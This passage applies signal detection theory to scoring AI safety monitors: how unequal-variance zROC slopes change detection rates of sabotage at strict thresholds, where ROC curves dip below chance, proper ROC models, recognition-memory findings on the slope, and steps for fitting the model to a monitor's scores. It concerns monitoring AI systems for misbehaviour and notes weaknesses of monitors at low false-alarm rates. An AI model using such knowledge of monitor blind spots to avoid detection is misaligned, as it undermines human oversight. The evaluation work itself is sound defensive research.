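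The usual argument for d_a, which Das and Geisler attribute to Simpson and Fitter, is that it predicts accuracy when an observer sees one case of each kind and picks the one with the larger value. Das and Geisler object that an ideal observer would not choose this way. Their objection matters less for monitors, because most operators treat a higher score as more suspicious. For those operators, d_a measures how well the score works as they use it.

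Although the three monitors have the same d_a, their detection rates differ greatly at strict thresholds. The equation of the zROC line gives the following:

| False-alarm rate | Wide (slope 0.6) | Even (slope 1.0) | Narrow (slope 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 53% | 22% | 7% |
| 1% | 70% | 50% | 33% |
| 5% | 82% | 75% | 70% |
| 10% | 87% | 85% | 85% |
| 20% | 92% | 93% | 95% |

In the earlier example of a million trajectories, of which 100 were bad, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 false alarms. At that rate, the wide monitor finds 53 of the bad trajectories and the narrow one finds 7. To match the wide monitor there, a monitor with a slope of 1.0 would need an AUROC of 0.987, and one with a slope of 1.4 would need 0.995. A monitor with a lower AUROC can even perform better at the false-alarm rates that matter. With a slope of 0.6 and an AUROC of 0.90, a monitor would detect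 36% of positives at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, still more than the even monitor.

At a false-alarm rate of 20% the order is reversed, so the curves must cross. Two lines with intercepts a₁ and a₂ and slopes s₁ and s₂ meet where

z(F) = (a₁ − a₂)/(s₂ − s₁)

The curves of the even and narrow monitors cross at a false-alarm rate of 10.4%, those of the wide and narrow monitors at 12.7%, and those of the wide and even monitors at 15.4%. Below 10.4%, the wide monitor is best and the narrow one worst. An average over false-alarm rates below 20%, the range Storf and colleagues used, would still include all three crossings.

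Real forecasts can differ in this way too. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, compared forecasts of rain in the western and eastern Sahel. In their test, the AUROCs did not differ significantly (p = 0.63), but the curves did (p = 0.015). An older test that assumes no particular curve shape gave weaker evidence that the curves differ (p = 0.09), so the difference in shape is likely but not certain.

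### How d′ drifts with the threshold

If an evaluator measures one pair of rates and calculates d′ in the usual way, the result depends on where the threshold happened to be. Subtracting z(F) from both sides of the zROC equation gives

d′ = μ/σ + (1/σ − 1) z(F)

Only a slope of 1 makes the last term disappear. For the three monitors, the formula gives these values of d′:

| False-alarm rate | Wide | Even | Narrow |
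|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

The wide monitor's d′ falls from 3.2 to 2.3 as its operators relax the threshold, although the monitor itself has not changed. An evaluator who tested it at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and assumed equal spreads would infer an AUROC of 0.987 instead of 0.95. If a second evaluator tested it at 20%, the two might conclude that they had tested different models, or that an update between the tests had made the monitor worse. The error is reversed for the narrow monitor, which appears to improve as its operators relax the threshold.

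The same error is common in studies of people. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* reanalysed 11 sets of data in which people reported whether they had seen a faint visual target. The standard deviation when the target was present averaged about 1.5 times the standard deviation when it was absent, a slope of roughly 0.66. The average d′ was 1.85, which was 29% higher than the average d_a when the researchers estimated the standard deviations from confidence ratings (1.43) and 36% higher when they used response times (1.36). The overestimate tended to be larger for people with stricter criteria, as the formula predicts for slopes below 1. The researchers also describe a hypothetical observer with a d_a of 0.39 whose d′ would be zero at a sufficiently lenient criterion, so a psychologist might conclude that the observer could not see the target at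 all.

### Where the curve falls below chance

The hypothetical observer's d′ reaches zero because the ROC curve touches the diagonal, where the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate. Every curve in this model does so somewhere between the two corners, unless the spreads are equal. Setting z(H) equal to z(F) in the equation of the line gives the crossing point:

z(F) = μ/(σ − 1)

The model predicts that the monitor does worse than chance on one side of this point. If the slope is below 1, this happens near the top right corner, at thresholds that flag nearly everything. For the wide monitor, it begins only at thresholds that flag more than 99.9999% of negatives, so no operator would notice it. If the slope is above 1, it happens near the bottom left corner, where operators want to work.

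A weak monitor with an AUROC of 0.70 and a slope of 1.4 has positives with a mean of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Its ROC curve therefore crosses the chance line at z(F) = 0.64/(0.71 − 1) = −2.26, or a false-alarm rate of about 1.2%. Below that rate, under the model, reviewers would find more misbehaviour by picking transcripts at random than by reading the ones the monitor flags. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the monitor would flag only 0.03% of positives, while a random draw of the same size would include 0.1% of them.

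How early the dip begins depends on both the AUROC and the slope. The table gives the false-alarm rate below which the curve is worse than chance:

| AUROC | Slope 1.2 | Slope 1.4 | Slope 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.002% | 1.2% | 12% |
| 0.80 | under 0.0001% | 0.015% | 3.0% |
| 0.90 | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% | 0.01% |

Hillis, Smith and Chen (2022), in *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, use the same quantity, μ/(σ − 1), to judge simulated data on radiologists. They count the dip as noticeable if the quantity is between −2 and 2. That standard suits judging a whole curve, but it is too lenient for monitors. A value of −2 puts the crossing at a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, and the weak monitor above passes with −2.26. A monitor with a slope above 1 would need a value below −3.09 to keep the dip below a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

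The dip is a symptom of how the model relates a score to the strength of the evidence. With unequal spreads, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at a score x is

ln LR(x) = x²/2 − (x − μ)²/(2σ²) − ln σ

The coefficient of x² in the log-likelihood ratio is ½(1 − 1/σ²), which is zero only if σ is 1. Otherwise the log-likelihood ratio is quadratic in x, so a higher score is not always stronger evidence.

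For the weak monitor, the parabola has a peak. The likelihood ratio reaches its maximum of 2.1 at a score of 1.32, which 9% of negatives exceed, and then declines. Above 2.57 it is less than 1, so under the model an extremely suspicious score is evidence that the case is negative. This happens because the positives' scores vary less than the negatives'. The positives have a higher mean, but their scores thin out so quickly above it that the extreme scores come mostly from negatives.

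When the positives are more spread out, the parabola opens upwards. Very low scores then also point to misbehaviour, and Landy explains that an ideal observer would use two cut-offs, answering "yes" above the upper one or below the lower one. For the wide monitor, with equal base rates and equally serious errors, the cut-offs would be at 1.45 and −5.05. About two negatives in ten million score below −5.05, so an operator would lose almost nothing by ignoring the lower cut-off.

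The same problem is visible in the shape of the ROC curve. Lowering the threshold slightly raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The ratio of the first increase to the second is the likelihood ratio at the threshold, and also the slope of the ordinary ROC curve at that point. If higher scores are always stronger evidence, the curve is steepest at the bottom left and flattens steadily towards the top right, and Gneiting and Vogel prove the converse. So if the curve bends the wrong way anywhere, getting steeper instead of flatter, some higher scores are weaker evidence than some lower ones. In the unequal-variance model, the curve bends the wrong way well before it falls below chance. The weak monitor's curve bends the wrong way at all false-alarm rates below 9%.

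### Is the dip real?

Most researchers treat the dip as an artefact of assuming normal distributions. Hillis and colleagues cite Pan and Metz's finding that curves fitted to reliable data on radiologists show no such dips, and conclude that the true curves probably have none. The dip also tends to occur where data are scarce. A researcher may fit a line to points with false-alarm rates between 5% and 50% and extend it to 0.1%, where the prediction depends entirely on the assumed tails of the two distributions.

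Another argument appeals to rationality. According to *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* (2013), a human observer's ratings should, in theory, rise with the likelihood ratio. A radiologist who learned that her "certainly diseased" cases were usually healthy would presumably change how she used the scale. Gneiting and Vogel quote Pesce and colleagues, who call direct use of a score "irrational" if its ROC curve is not concave, and "unethical when applied to medical decisions".

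This argument is weaker for a monitor, because its score need not follow the likelihood ratio. A classifier that outputs accurate probabilities of misbehaviour does follow it, since that probability always rises with the likelihood ratio. But its probabilities may be accurate only on data like its training data, and a prompted judge has usually had no training on the scale it uses. If the monitor gives a few kinds of innocent transcript higher suspicion scores than any real sabotage, the dip is real. Researchers have found monitors for which some moderately high scores were stronger evidence of misbehaviour than some higher scores.

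When a monitor's scores really do rank cases in the wrong order, correcting the order can help. Sacchetto and Gasparini (2018), in *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems*, give a small example that also applies to monitors. A third of negatives score low, a third score in the middle and a third score high. Out of every 18 positives, 1 scores low, 10 score in the middle and 7 score high. Flagging only the high scores detects 39% of positives at a false-alarm rate of 33%, while flagging only the middle scores detects 56% at the same rate. Ranking the middle band first raises the AUROC from 0.61 to 0.67. The original curve never fell below chance, so staying above the diagonal does not guarantee that the scores rank cases correctly.

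A more cautious correction is to merge bands that are out of order. In the example, the operator would treat middle and high scores as equally suspicious. If there were time to review only half of them, the operator would choose at random, which would detect 47% of positives at a false-alarm rate of 33%. Gneiting and Vogel describe an algorithm that does this merging for any set of scores. It replaces the ROC curve with its concave hull, the lowest curve that lies on or above every point and whose slope never increases from left to right.

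### Proper ROC models

Statisticians call an ROC curve proper if its slope never increases from left to right, and a proper curve can't fall below chance. A proper ROC model can produce only proper curves. Restricting the model with two normal distributions to proper curves would not be useful, because the distributions would need equal spreads and the zROC slope would always be 1.

The proper binormal model keeps the two normal distributions with unequal spreads but assumes that the observer ranks cases by the likelihood ratio instead of the raw score. Sacchetto and Gasparini prove that thresholding the likelihood ratio always gives a proper curve, whatever the distributions. For the weak monitor, the proper curve starts with a slope of 2.1, the maximum of the likelihood ratio. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it predicts a detection rate of 2.1%, compared with 0.9% for the ordinary curve. Other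 proper models use pairs of gamma, beta or chi-squared distributions, and *A placement-value based approach to concave ROC analysis* (2024) cites several of them.

Gneiting and Vogel fit the ROC curve directly, without modelling the two sets of scores. They use the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The AUROC is β/(α + β), and the curve is proper if α ≤ 1 and β ≥ 2 − α. They tested this model on two medical markers, a set of rain forecasts and a machine-learning classifier that predicted which receptor HIV uses to enter cells. The ordinary binormal fits had slopes of 0.78 and 0.72 for the medical markers, 1.22 for the rain forecasts and 0.65 for the classifier, so none of the four binormal curves was proper.

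For the HIV classifier, requiring a proper curve doubled the binormal model's distance from the data, from 0.019 to 0.039, while the beta model's distance rose only from 0.023 to 0.025. For the rain forecasts, the best beta curve was already proper and fitted slightly better than the unrestricted binormal curve. These results suggest that an evaluator can allow for a slope other than 1 without accepting a curve that dips below chance. On the HIV data, though, Gneiting and Vogel's goodness-of-fit test rejected both models (p = 0.001), so neither described that classifier exactly.

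The choice of model makes little difference for a strong monitor. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the ordinary and proper binormal curves for the narrow monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 are almost identical, because its likelihood ratio keeps rising with the score until only about two negatives in 100,000 score higher. For a weak monitor with a slope well above 1, the two models disagree at the false-alarm rates that matter to operators, and only a large test set could show which is right. The ordinary model predicts that the weak monitor would catch about 9 of 1,000 positives at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while the proper model predicts about 21. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the predictions are 0.3 and 2, which are too close to distinguish with 1,000 positives.

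A proper model also assumes that no dip exists, so a good fit elsewhere on the curve is not evidence that the highest scores are trustworthy. The most direct check is to read the highest-scoring transcripts to see how many are innocent. But an operator who finds a dip should hesitate to act on it. Ranking cases by an estimated likelihood ratio could leave the most alarming transcripts unread because transcripts with similar scores happened to be harmless in one test set.

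## What recognition-memory research learned about the slope

Most of what researchers know about the zROC slope comes from experiments in which people judge whether they have seen an item before. The slope in these experiments is usually below 1. The standard interpretation is that studied items vary more in how familiar they seem than new items do. Egan described asymmetric ROC curves for memory in a 1958 technical report, and psychologists still disagree about what causes the asymmetry.

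### The old/new task

In the standard experiment, people study a list of words and then see those words mixed with new ones. They rate each word on a scale from "sure new" to "sure old". To draw the ROC curve, researchers first count only "sure old" as a yes, then also "probably old", and so on down the scale. Suppose that one very patient person rates 1,000 old words and 1,000 new ones:

| Rating | Old words | New words | H | F | z(H) | z(F) |
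|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure old | 421 | 67 | 0.42 | 0.07 | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| Probably old | 158 | 92 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Guess old | 147 | 150 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Guess new | 115 | 191 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Probably new | 78 | 191 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Sure new | 81 | 309 | 1.00 | 1.00 | | |

Whenever z(F) rises by 0.5, z(H) rises by 0.4, so the slope is 0.8. Under the unequal-variance model, this means that the standard deviation of strength is 1.25 times as large for old words as for new words. Chen, Heathcote and colleagues (2023) say in *Greater target or lure variability?* that this is close to the usual result in experiments with words. They add that the wider spread of old items explains why confidence is a better guide to accuracy when people answer "old" than when they answer "new". The imaginary person is right about 86% of the words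 rated "sure old" and 79% of those rated "sure new".

Researchers collect confidence ratings because they can't estimate the slope from a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates. *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* notes that a longer scale provides more data but also adds thresholds to estimate. A six-point scale provides ten independent rates, and the model has seven unknowns: five thresholds, the distance between the means, and the ratio of the spreads.

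### Words and faces

Chen and colleagues suspected that slopes below 1 might be peculiar to long lists of words. In their first experiment, 80 students studied lists of 24 words or 24 computer-generated faces. Each word appeared for 0.75 seconds and each face, being harder to remember, for 1.75 seconds. Each student had up to 768 test trials with each kind of material, and a points game rewarded them for using the whole rating scale. The 67 students left after exclusions had a mean slope of 0.68 for words and 0.88 for faces. Both slopes indicate a wider spread for old items, but neither was especially close to 0.8.

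Two smaller experiments tested short-term memory. People saw a short list of items and, about a second later, a single test item. With six-item lists, the mean slopes were 0.71 for words and 0.75 for faces. With three-item lists, they were 0.47 for words and 0.77 for faces.

The figure of 0.47 is less certain than the others. Many people found the three-word lists so easy that they rarely used any but the two most confident ratings, and Chen and colleagues could calculate a slope for only 21 of 27 people. The zROC for words was also slightly curved, which the unequal-variance model could not reproduce. A very accurate person's slope can be almost meaningless: one participant had a slope of 5.42 for faces in one list position because their false-alarm rate changed by less than one percentage point over the whole scale. But a statistical model that pulls extreme individual estimates towards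 the group average still gave 0.48 for the three-word lists, so a few extreme participants don't explain the low value.

### Slopes above 1

Some studies have found the reverse pattern. In 2008, Yotsumoto and colleagues showed people three striped patterns (gratings) followed by a test pattern, and found slopes between 1.1 and 1.3. In 2018, Wixted and colleagues fitted models to eyewitness lineups and found that innocent fillers varied more than guilty suspects. Chen and colleagues ran their experiments partly to see whether faces or short delays produce such reversals, and found that neither did.

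In lineup experiments, the slope may partly result from how the experimenters chose their test items. Every witness sees the same suspect, but the experimenters often draw the fillers at random from a large pool of photographs, which gives the fillers an extra source of variety. When all witnesses see the same fillers, a model with equal spreads usually fits best.

The gratings may need a different explanation. Some theories assume that people compare a test item with each item in memory, and that an item always matches its own stored copy perfectly. After a three-item list, a new pattern has three variable matches and an old one has only two, so new patterns should vary more. But Chen and colleagues also used three-item lists and found the opposite, so a short list alone does not produce this pattern. The gratings resembled one another much more closely than the words or faces did, which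 may have mattered.

A slope above 1 can also come from the choice of which class to call positive. Swapping the two classes turns a slope of 0.8 into 1.25. Readers therefore need to know what counted as a hit to interpret a slope from a change-detection experiment, where people judge whether a second stimulus is the same as the first. *Recollection and familiarity support auditory working memory* (Hawkins, Venezia and colleagues, 2024) counts "same" as the yes answer. Changed stimuli are the more variable class, so the asymmetry is the reverse of the usual one. *Change detection and repetition detection reflect functionally distinct forms of visual working memory* (2025) describes both steep and shallow curves in visual working memory.

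### The claim that slopes are constant

In the early 1990s, Ratcliff and colleagues found that the slope stayed near 0.8 when people had more time to study, paid closer attention or saw items more often. They proposed that the slope is constant. The finding conflicted with several theories of memory, which predicted that the slope would fall considerably as memory improved.

Later experiments contradicted the generalisation. *Forgetting tracked by recognition of pictures* (Laming, 2021) reports one of the clearest, in which 33 people saw 1,000 pictures and took ten recognition tests, the first about an hour later on average and the last after nearly four months. As the pictures faded from memory, the curves became more symmetric. With the spread of new pictures set to 1, the spread of old pictures exceeded 1 by about 0.275 times the distance between the means. This gives a slope of 0.88 when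 the means are 0.5 apart, 0.80 when they are 0.9 apart and 0.65 when they are 2 apart. The familiar slope of 0.8 may therefore partly reflect how hard psychologists usually make their tests. However, Laming pooled everyone's answers, which can exaggerate the spread if some people remember much more than others.

The slope doesn't always fall when memory improves. Spanton and Berry (2022), in *Does variability in recognition memory scale with mean memory strength or encoding variability?*, mention a reanalysis in which repeated study improved memory but left the slope unchanged. In another study, the slope changed with list length but not with study time. Nobody has found a rule that predicts which manipulations will change the slope.

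### Does uneven learning cause the spread?

The most popular explanation for the wider spread is that people learn some items better than others, because their attention wanders or because some words are more memorable. Suppose that every word has a baseline strength B and that studying it adds an amount A, which differs from word to word. New words have only the baseline. The variance of the old words is then

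σ_o² = σ_B² + σ_A² + 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ is the correlation between a word's baseline strength and what study adds to it. With σ_B = 1 and no correlation, σ_A must be 0.75 to give the old words a standard deviation of 1.25. If A and B are normal and independent, the old words' strengths are normal too, and the zROC is straight.

Variable learning does not guarantee a slope below 1. If weak words gain more from study than strong ones, ρ is negative. At ρ = −0.3, σ_A would have to be about 1.1 to give the same spread. At ρ = −0.5, any σ_A below 1 would make old words less variable than new ones.

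Koen and Yonelinas tested the idea in 2010. Some people studied every word for 2.5 seconds, and others studied half the words for one second and half for four. Mixing the durations did not widen the spread of the old words' strengths. Critics replied that two fixed durations produce a mixture of two groups, whereas the theory assumes one normal distribution. The effect would also have been hard to see, because even if the four-second words ended up half a standard deviation stronger than the one-second words, mixing them would raise the old words' standard deviation only from 1.25 to 1.27.

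To answer the critics, Spanton and Berry (2020), in *The unequal variance signal-detection model of recognition memory*, varied the conditions of learning along a continuous scale. They ran three experiments with 40 people each. In the first, study times were either all three seconds or normally distributed around three seconds. In the second, people memorised pictures while judging whether spoken digits were odd or even, and the digits came at regular or irregular intervals. In the third, the words were either all of similar frequency in everyday English or ranged from common to rare. The estimated standard deviations of old items, relative to new ones, were:

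| What the experiment varied | Held steady | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Study time | 1.47 | 1.42 |
| Attention | 1.49 | 1.39 |
| Word frequency | 1.41 | 1.43 |

None of the manipulations widened the spread. The difference for attention was in the wrong direction and statistically weak, and memory was also better in the condition with regular digits.

The manipulations hardly affected memory, so this is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. Study time had an average correlation of only 0.05 with people's confidence ratings, and word frequency had one of −0.10, so neither accounted for more than about 1% of the variation. Spanton and Berry also point out that almost anything that affects learning could count as a source of variability, which makes the theory difficult to refute.

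### Stronger memories and wider spreads

In all three experiments, people with better memory also tended to have a wider spread of old items. In 2022, Spanton and Berry tested this relation directly. They made memory weaker by giving people the digit task during study, and they separately varied how much the words differed in frequency, concreteness, length and the age at which people usually learn them. With more varied words, the results of the first experiment were as follows:

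| | Distance between means | Standard deviation of old words | zROC slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the digit task | 1.50 | 1.43 | 0.70 |
| With the digit task | 0.92 | 1.27 | 0.79 |

Less varied words gave nearly the same results, with standard deviations of 1.36 and 1.28. Memory strength affected the spread, but word variety had no detectable effect on it.

The other two experiments are harder to interpret. In the second, more varied words had a wider spread, but people also remembered them better. The third mixed varied and similar words in one list. After study, the standard deviation was 1.42 for the varied words and 1.28 for the similar ones, but the varied words were also about 0.16 further from the new words. Spanton and Berry conclude that they can't separate the effect of variety from that of better memory, which may be too cautious. Across people in that experiment, the spread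 grew by roughly a quarter for each unit of distance. At that rate, the extra distance would raise the standard deviation only from 1.28 to about 1.33, leaving most of the difference unexplained. Variable learning could account for the rest, although a relation across people need not hold across kinds of words.

The relation across people is weaker evidence than it appears, because researchers calculate both the spread and the distance between the means by dividing by the fitted slope. If chance makes someone's slope too low, both estimates come out too high, so they will correlate across people even if the true values are unrelated. This problem affects the comparison between conditions with and without the digit task much less.

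If the relation is real, several theories could explain it. Minerva 2, SAM and REM, among others, assume that people judge a test item by its combined match with everything in memory, and that larger matches vary more. But SAM and Minerva 2 can produce the opposite pattern with other plausible settings, so finding a wider spread for stronger memories does little to confirm them.

### Attention, recollection and thresholds

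Other explanations assume that old items fall into distinct groups. In DeCarlo's mixture model, people attend to a proportion λ of the items and not to the rest. If the unattended items gain no strength at all, the hit rate at threshold t is

H = λΦ(d_A − t) + (1 − λ)Φ(−t)

where d_A is the strength that attention adds. Each group has the same spread as the new items, but together the old items have a variance of 1 + λ(1 − λ)d_A², which for a given d_A is greatest when people attend to half of them. The zROC is gently bent, with a slope that is lowest in the middle and closer to 1 at both ends.

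Yonelinas's dual-process model assumes that people sometimes recollect the moment when they studied an item. They do so with probability R and then answer "sure old". Otherwise they rely on familiarity, which has equal spreads for old and new items:

H = R + (1 − R)Φ(d′ − t)

H does not fall below R however strict the threshold is, so the zROC flattens at the left and curves upwards. The unequal-variance model requires a straight line, so the shape of the zROC should distinguish the two models. The evidence is mixed. Earlier studies found curved zROCs for travel scenes and odours and mostly straight ones for words, but Chen and colleagues found straight zROCs for faces and slightly curved ones for words in the short-term tasks.

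Better support for recollection comes from experiments that change the asymmetry selectively. Hawkins and colleagues asked people to detect changes in speech sounds and tones. By the model's estimate, changes of syllable produced more recollection than changes of pitch or location, without a matching rise in familiarity. When they played brief tones through masking noise, the estimated recollection disappeared and familiarity remained. An unequal-variance model could also describe these results, as changes in spread. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that the two models produce very similar curves and generally support similar conclusions.

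Threshold models go further and do without graded familiarity. In the simplest version, people detect an old item with probability R and otherwise guess, which gives

H = R + (1 − R)F

This is a straight line on the ordinary ROC plot. The imaginary person's ratings don't fit it, because R would have to rise from 0.38 at the strictest threshold to 0.74 at the most lenient. A version in which people can also detect that an item is new still predicts a straight line.

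Curved ROCs from confidence ratings don't rule out threshold models. Laming argues that people judge each picture relative to the one before, so a picture they recognise may move up the scale without reaching "definitely old". If recognised pictures are spread over the top few ratings, the curve bends even if recognition is all-or-none. Laming's argument doesn't apply to plain yes/no answers, and Dube and Rotello reported in 2012 that ROCs from these are curved too. The dispute has continued, and the answer seems to depend on the task. According to *Stimulus Effects and the Mediation of Recognition Memory*, people appear to use graded evidence when they rank items by how likely they are to be old, but all-or-none evidence in some tasks with confidence ratings.

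### Choosing instead of rating

Confidence ratings may cause some of the trouble, and asking people to choose between items avoids them. In *Testing the foundations of signal detection theory in recognition memory*, Kellen, Winiger and colleagues (2021) had people look for one old item among several new ones, or one new item among several old ones. If the ROC is symmetric, people should do equally well at both tasks, whatever the shape of the distributions. With sets of four, five or six items, they were worse at finding the new one. This evidence for asymmetry doesn't depend on rating scales or on assuming normal distributions.

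This assumes that people use the same memory evidence in both tasks. Meyer-Grant and Klauer (2022), in *Does ROC asymmetry reverse when detecting new stimuli?*, tested that assumption on 48 people who had studied about 300 faces in each of two sessions. The test showed two faces at a time. In one session, people rated their confidence that the pair included an old face, then clicked on the face more likely to be old. In the other, they looked for a new face.

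If old faces vary more, the asymmetry should reverse when people look for new ones, because new faces are now the positives. It did. The average slope was 0.86 in the search for old faces and 1.07 in the search for new ones. (With pairs of faces these slopes are only approximately the ratio of the two spreads.)

When a pair contains one old and one new face, choosing the old one and choosing the new one are the same problem, so accuracy should be equal even if the ROC is asymmetric. But people chose correctly 64.9% of the time when looking for the old face and 61.1% when looking for the new one. Meyer-Grant and Klauer concluded that people use different information in the two tasks. This conclusion also undermined the test by Kellen and colleagues.

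A year later, Meyer-Grant, Kellen and colleagues (2023) partly reversed their conclusion in *ROC Asymmetry and the Target-Probe Invariance Assumption in Recognition Memory*. They report that occasional guessing may have contaminated the choices, and that the earlier test of asymmetry can stand after all. If people guessed only when looking for new faces, they would have to guess on about a quarter of those trials to produce the whole difference. That seems a lot for occasional guessing, although some of the difference could be due to chance.

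Choices between items also support a model that abandons normal distributions. *Extreme-Value Signal Detection Theory for Recognition Memory* argues that psychologists adopted the normal distribution mainly for historical convenience. It proposes the Gumbel distribution for minima, which describes the lowest of many random values and has a long tail on the low side. If old and new items have such distributions with the same spread, and the old items are simply stronger, the ROC curve is

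H = Fᵏ

where k lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when memory is better. Between false-alarm rates of 7% and 69%, the average zROC slope is about 0.85 for k = 0.6, 0.70 for k = 0.3 and 0.54 for k = 0.1. So the slope is below 1 although the spreads are equal, and it falls as memory improves without any further assumption. The zROC is so nearly straight that few experiments could detect the bend.

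Unlike the Gumbel model, the unequal-variance model also predicts that the least familiar items, those below a lower cut-off, are more likely to be old than new. Meyer-Grant and Klauer call that prediction implausible, though it affects almost no items.

In a stronger test, people pick out a new item from sets with equal numbers of old and new ones. Under the Gumbel model, the chance that the least familiar item is new is 1/(1 + k), whether the set contains one of each or five of each. Normal distributions generally predict that accuracy will change with set size. *Extreme-Value Signal Detection Theory for Recognition Memory* reports a new experiment that confirmed the Gumbel prediction. *Are Recognition Decisions in Visual Working Memory Different?* accepts the Gumbel model as the best description of long-term recognition and applies the same kind of test to short-term visual memory. Confirming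 this prediction is better evidence than another close fit to an ROC curve, because the prediction could easily have failed. But an experiment confirms constant accuracy by finding no difference, so the strength of the evidence depends on how small a difference the experiment could have detected.

### Why a good fit does not identify the cause

Decades of curve fitting have established that the ROC for recognition memory is usually curved and asymmetric, and that a zROC slope below 1 describes it well for many materials and delays. They have not established that old memories really have a wider spread. The following table shows the hit rates that five models predict, with settings chosen to come close to the imaginary person's ratings:

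| False-alarm rate | Unequal variance (slope 0.8) | Dual process (R = 0.22, d′ = 0.87) | Mixture (λ = 0.75, d_A = 1.6) | Gumbel (k = 0.3) | Threshold (R = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7% | 23% | 5% | 13% | 50% |
| 7% | 42% | 43% | 42% | 44% | 53% |
| 16% | 58% | 57% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| 31% | 73% | 72% | 73% | 70% | 65% |
| 50% | 84% | 85% | 83% | 81% | 75% |
| 69% | 92% | 93% | 91% | 90% | 85% |

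The simple threshold model differs clearly from the other four, which differ from one another in hit rate by no more than four percentage points at false-alarm rates of 7% and above. In two of Spanton and Berry's 2020 experiments, each person judged 130 old and 130 new items per condition, so that person's hit rate, if near 50%, had a standard error of more than four points.

Unsurprisingly, then, their comparison of models was inconclusive. Averaged over the six conditions of the three experiments, the unequal-variance model fitted best for 37% of people, the dual-process model for 36% and the mixture model for 27%, but the mixture model had the smallest total error in five of the six conditions. In 2026, Levi and colleagues, who simulated memory data to compare measures of sensitivity, still described three major families of models that might generate such data.

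How people make decisions may also affect the slope. If the threshold for "sure old" varies more from trial to trial than the other thresholds, the slope can change even when the memories stay the same. Models that also account for response times estimate a smaller difference in spread than the zROC slope suggests, partly because they assign some of the variation to the decision rather than to memory.

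The unequal-variance and dual-process models in the table differ most at very low false-alarm rates, where a typical recognition experiment has no data. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the dual-process model predicts more than three times as many hits as the unequal-variance model, but someone who judges 130 new words can't have a measured false-alarm rate between zero and 0.8%. Laming regards the two kinds of model as formulations of the same data, and the conflict between them as a matter of how researchers talk about recognition. That is fair for most of the ROC curves psychologists have collected, but it goes too far as a claim about the models.

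## Fitting the model to a monitor's scores

Psychologists can ask one person for only a few hundred judgements, but an evaluator can run a monitor on thousands of transcripts, so the slope should be easier to estimate for a monitor than for a person. Most of the difficulty comes from deciding which transcripts to analyse together and from monitors that use only a few distinct scores.

### The steps

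1. Choose the unit on which one alarm costs one review. If reviewers receive whole trajectories, combine each trajectory's step scores into one number in the same way as the deployed system does, for instance by taking the highest.
2. Sort the scores into ordered levels. A judge with few distinct scores already provides them. For a continuous probe score, cut the scale into about ten levels, with several of the cuts at the strict end.
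3. Calculate H and F with the threshold at each level, and plot z(H) against z(F). If a rate is 0 or 1, first add the half-cases described earlier, which is called the log-linear correction.
4. Fit the unequal-variance model to the counts by maximum likelihood.
5. Draw whole tasks at random with replacement, refit the model, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the estimates is a bootstrap interval.
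6. Check whether the points bend away from a straight line.
7. Fit the equal-variance model too, and compare the two fits.

Calculating the means and standard deviations directly from the raw scores, without using levels, works only if the raw scores are normally distributed. The model for levels makes a weaker assumption, that some stretching of the scale would make both distributions normal, because the ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores.

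The log-linear correction is for the plot and for measures based on a single threshold. If a monitor raises no false alarms at some level, the corrected point lies at z(F) = −2.81 with 200 negatives and at −3.48 with 2,000, so z(F) there depends only on the number of negatives. Maximum likelihood uses the raw counts and needs no correction, but it can't place a threshold between two levels if one of them is empty for both classes. Merging the two levels solves this.

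### An invented judge

Suppose a judge scores 200 positives and 200 negatives from 1 to 6. Each row shows the rates with the threshold set at that row's score.

| Score | Positives | Negatives | H | F | z(H) | z(F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 89 | 4 | 0.445 | 0.020 | −0.14 | −2.05 |
| 5 | 28 | 8 | 0.585 | 0.060 | 0.21 | −1.55 |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 0.705 | 0.140 | 0.54 | −1.08 |
| 3 | 24 | 32 | 0.825 | 0.300 | 0.93 | −0.52 |
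| 2 | 19 | 50 | 0.920 | 0.550 | 1.41 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 16 | 90 | 1 | 1 | | |

The model places five thresholds, t₁ to t₅, on the scale of evidence, and a case gets score j if its evidence lies between t₍ⱼ₋₁₎ and tⱼ. (The lowest score has no lower limit and the highest no upper limit.) The probabilities are

Pr(score j | negative) = Φ(tⱼ) − Φ(t₍ⱼ₋₁₎)

Pr(score j | positive) = Φ((tⱼ − μ)/σ) − Φ((t₍ⱼ₋₁₎ − μ)/σ)

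*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* uses equations of this form for people's confidence ratings. The log-likelihood is the sum, over all twelve cells of the table, of the count times the logarithm of its probability. A numerical optimiser finds the five thresholds, μ and σ that make it as large as possible. Here μ is 1.85 and σ is 1.41, which gives:

| | Estimate | Rough 95% interval |
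|---|---|---|
| zROC slope | 0.71 | 0.55 to 0.90 |
| d_a | 1.51 | 1.27 to 1.75 |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.89 |

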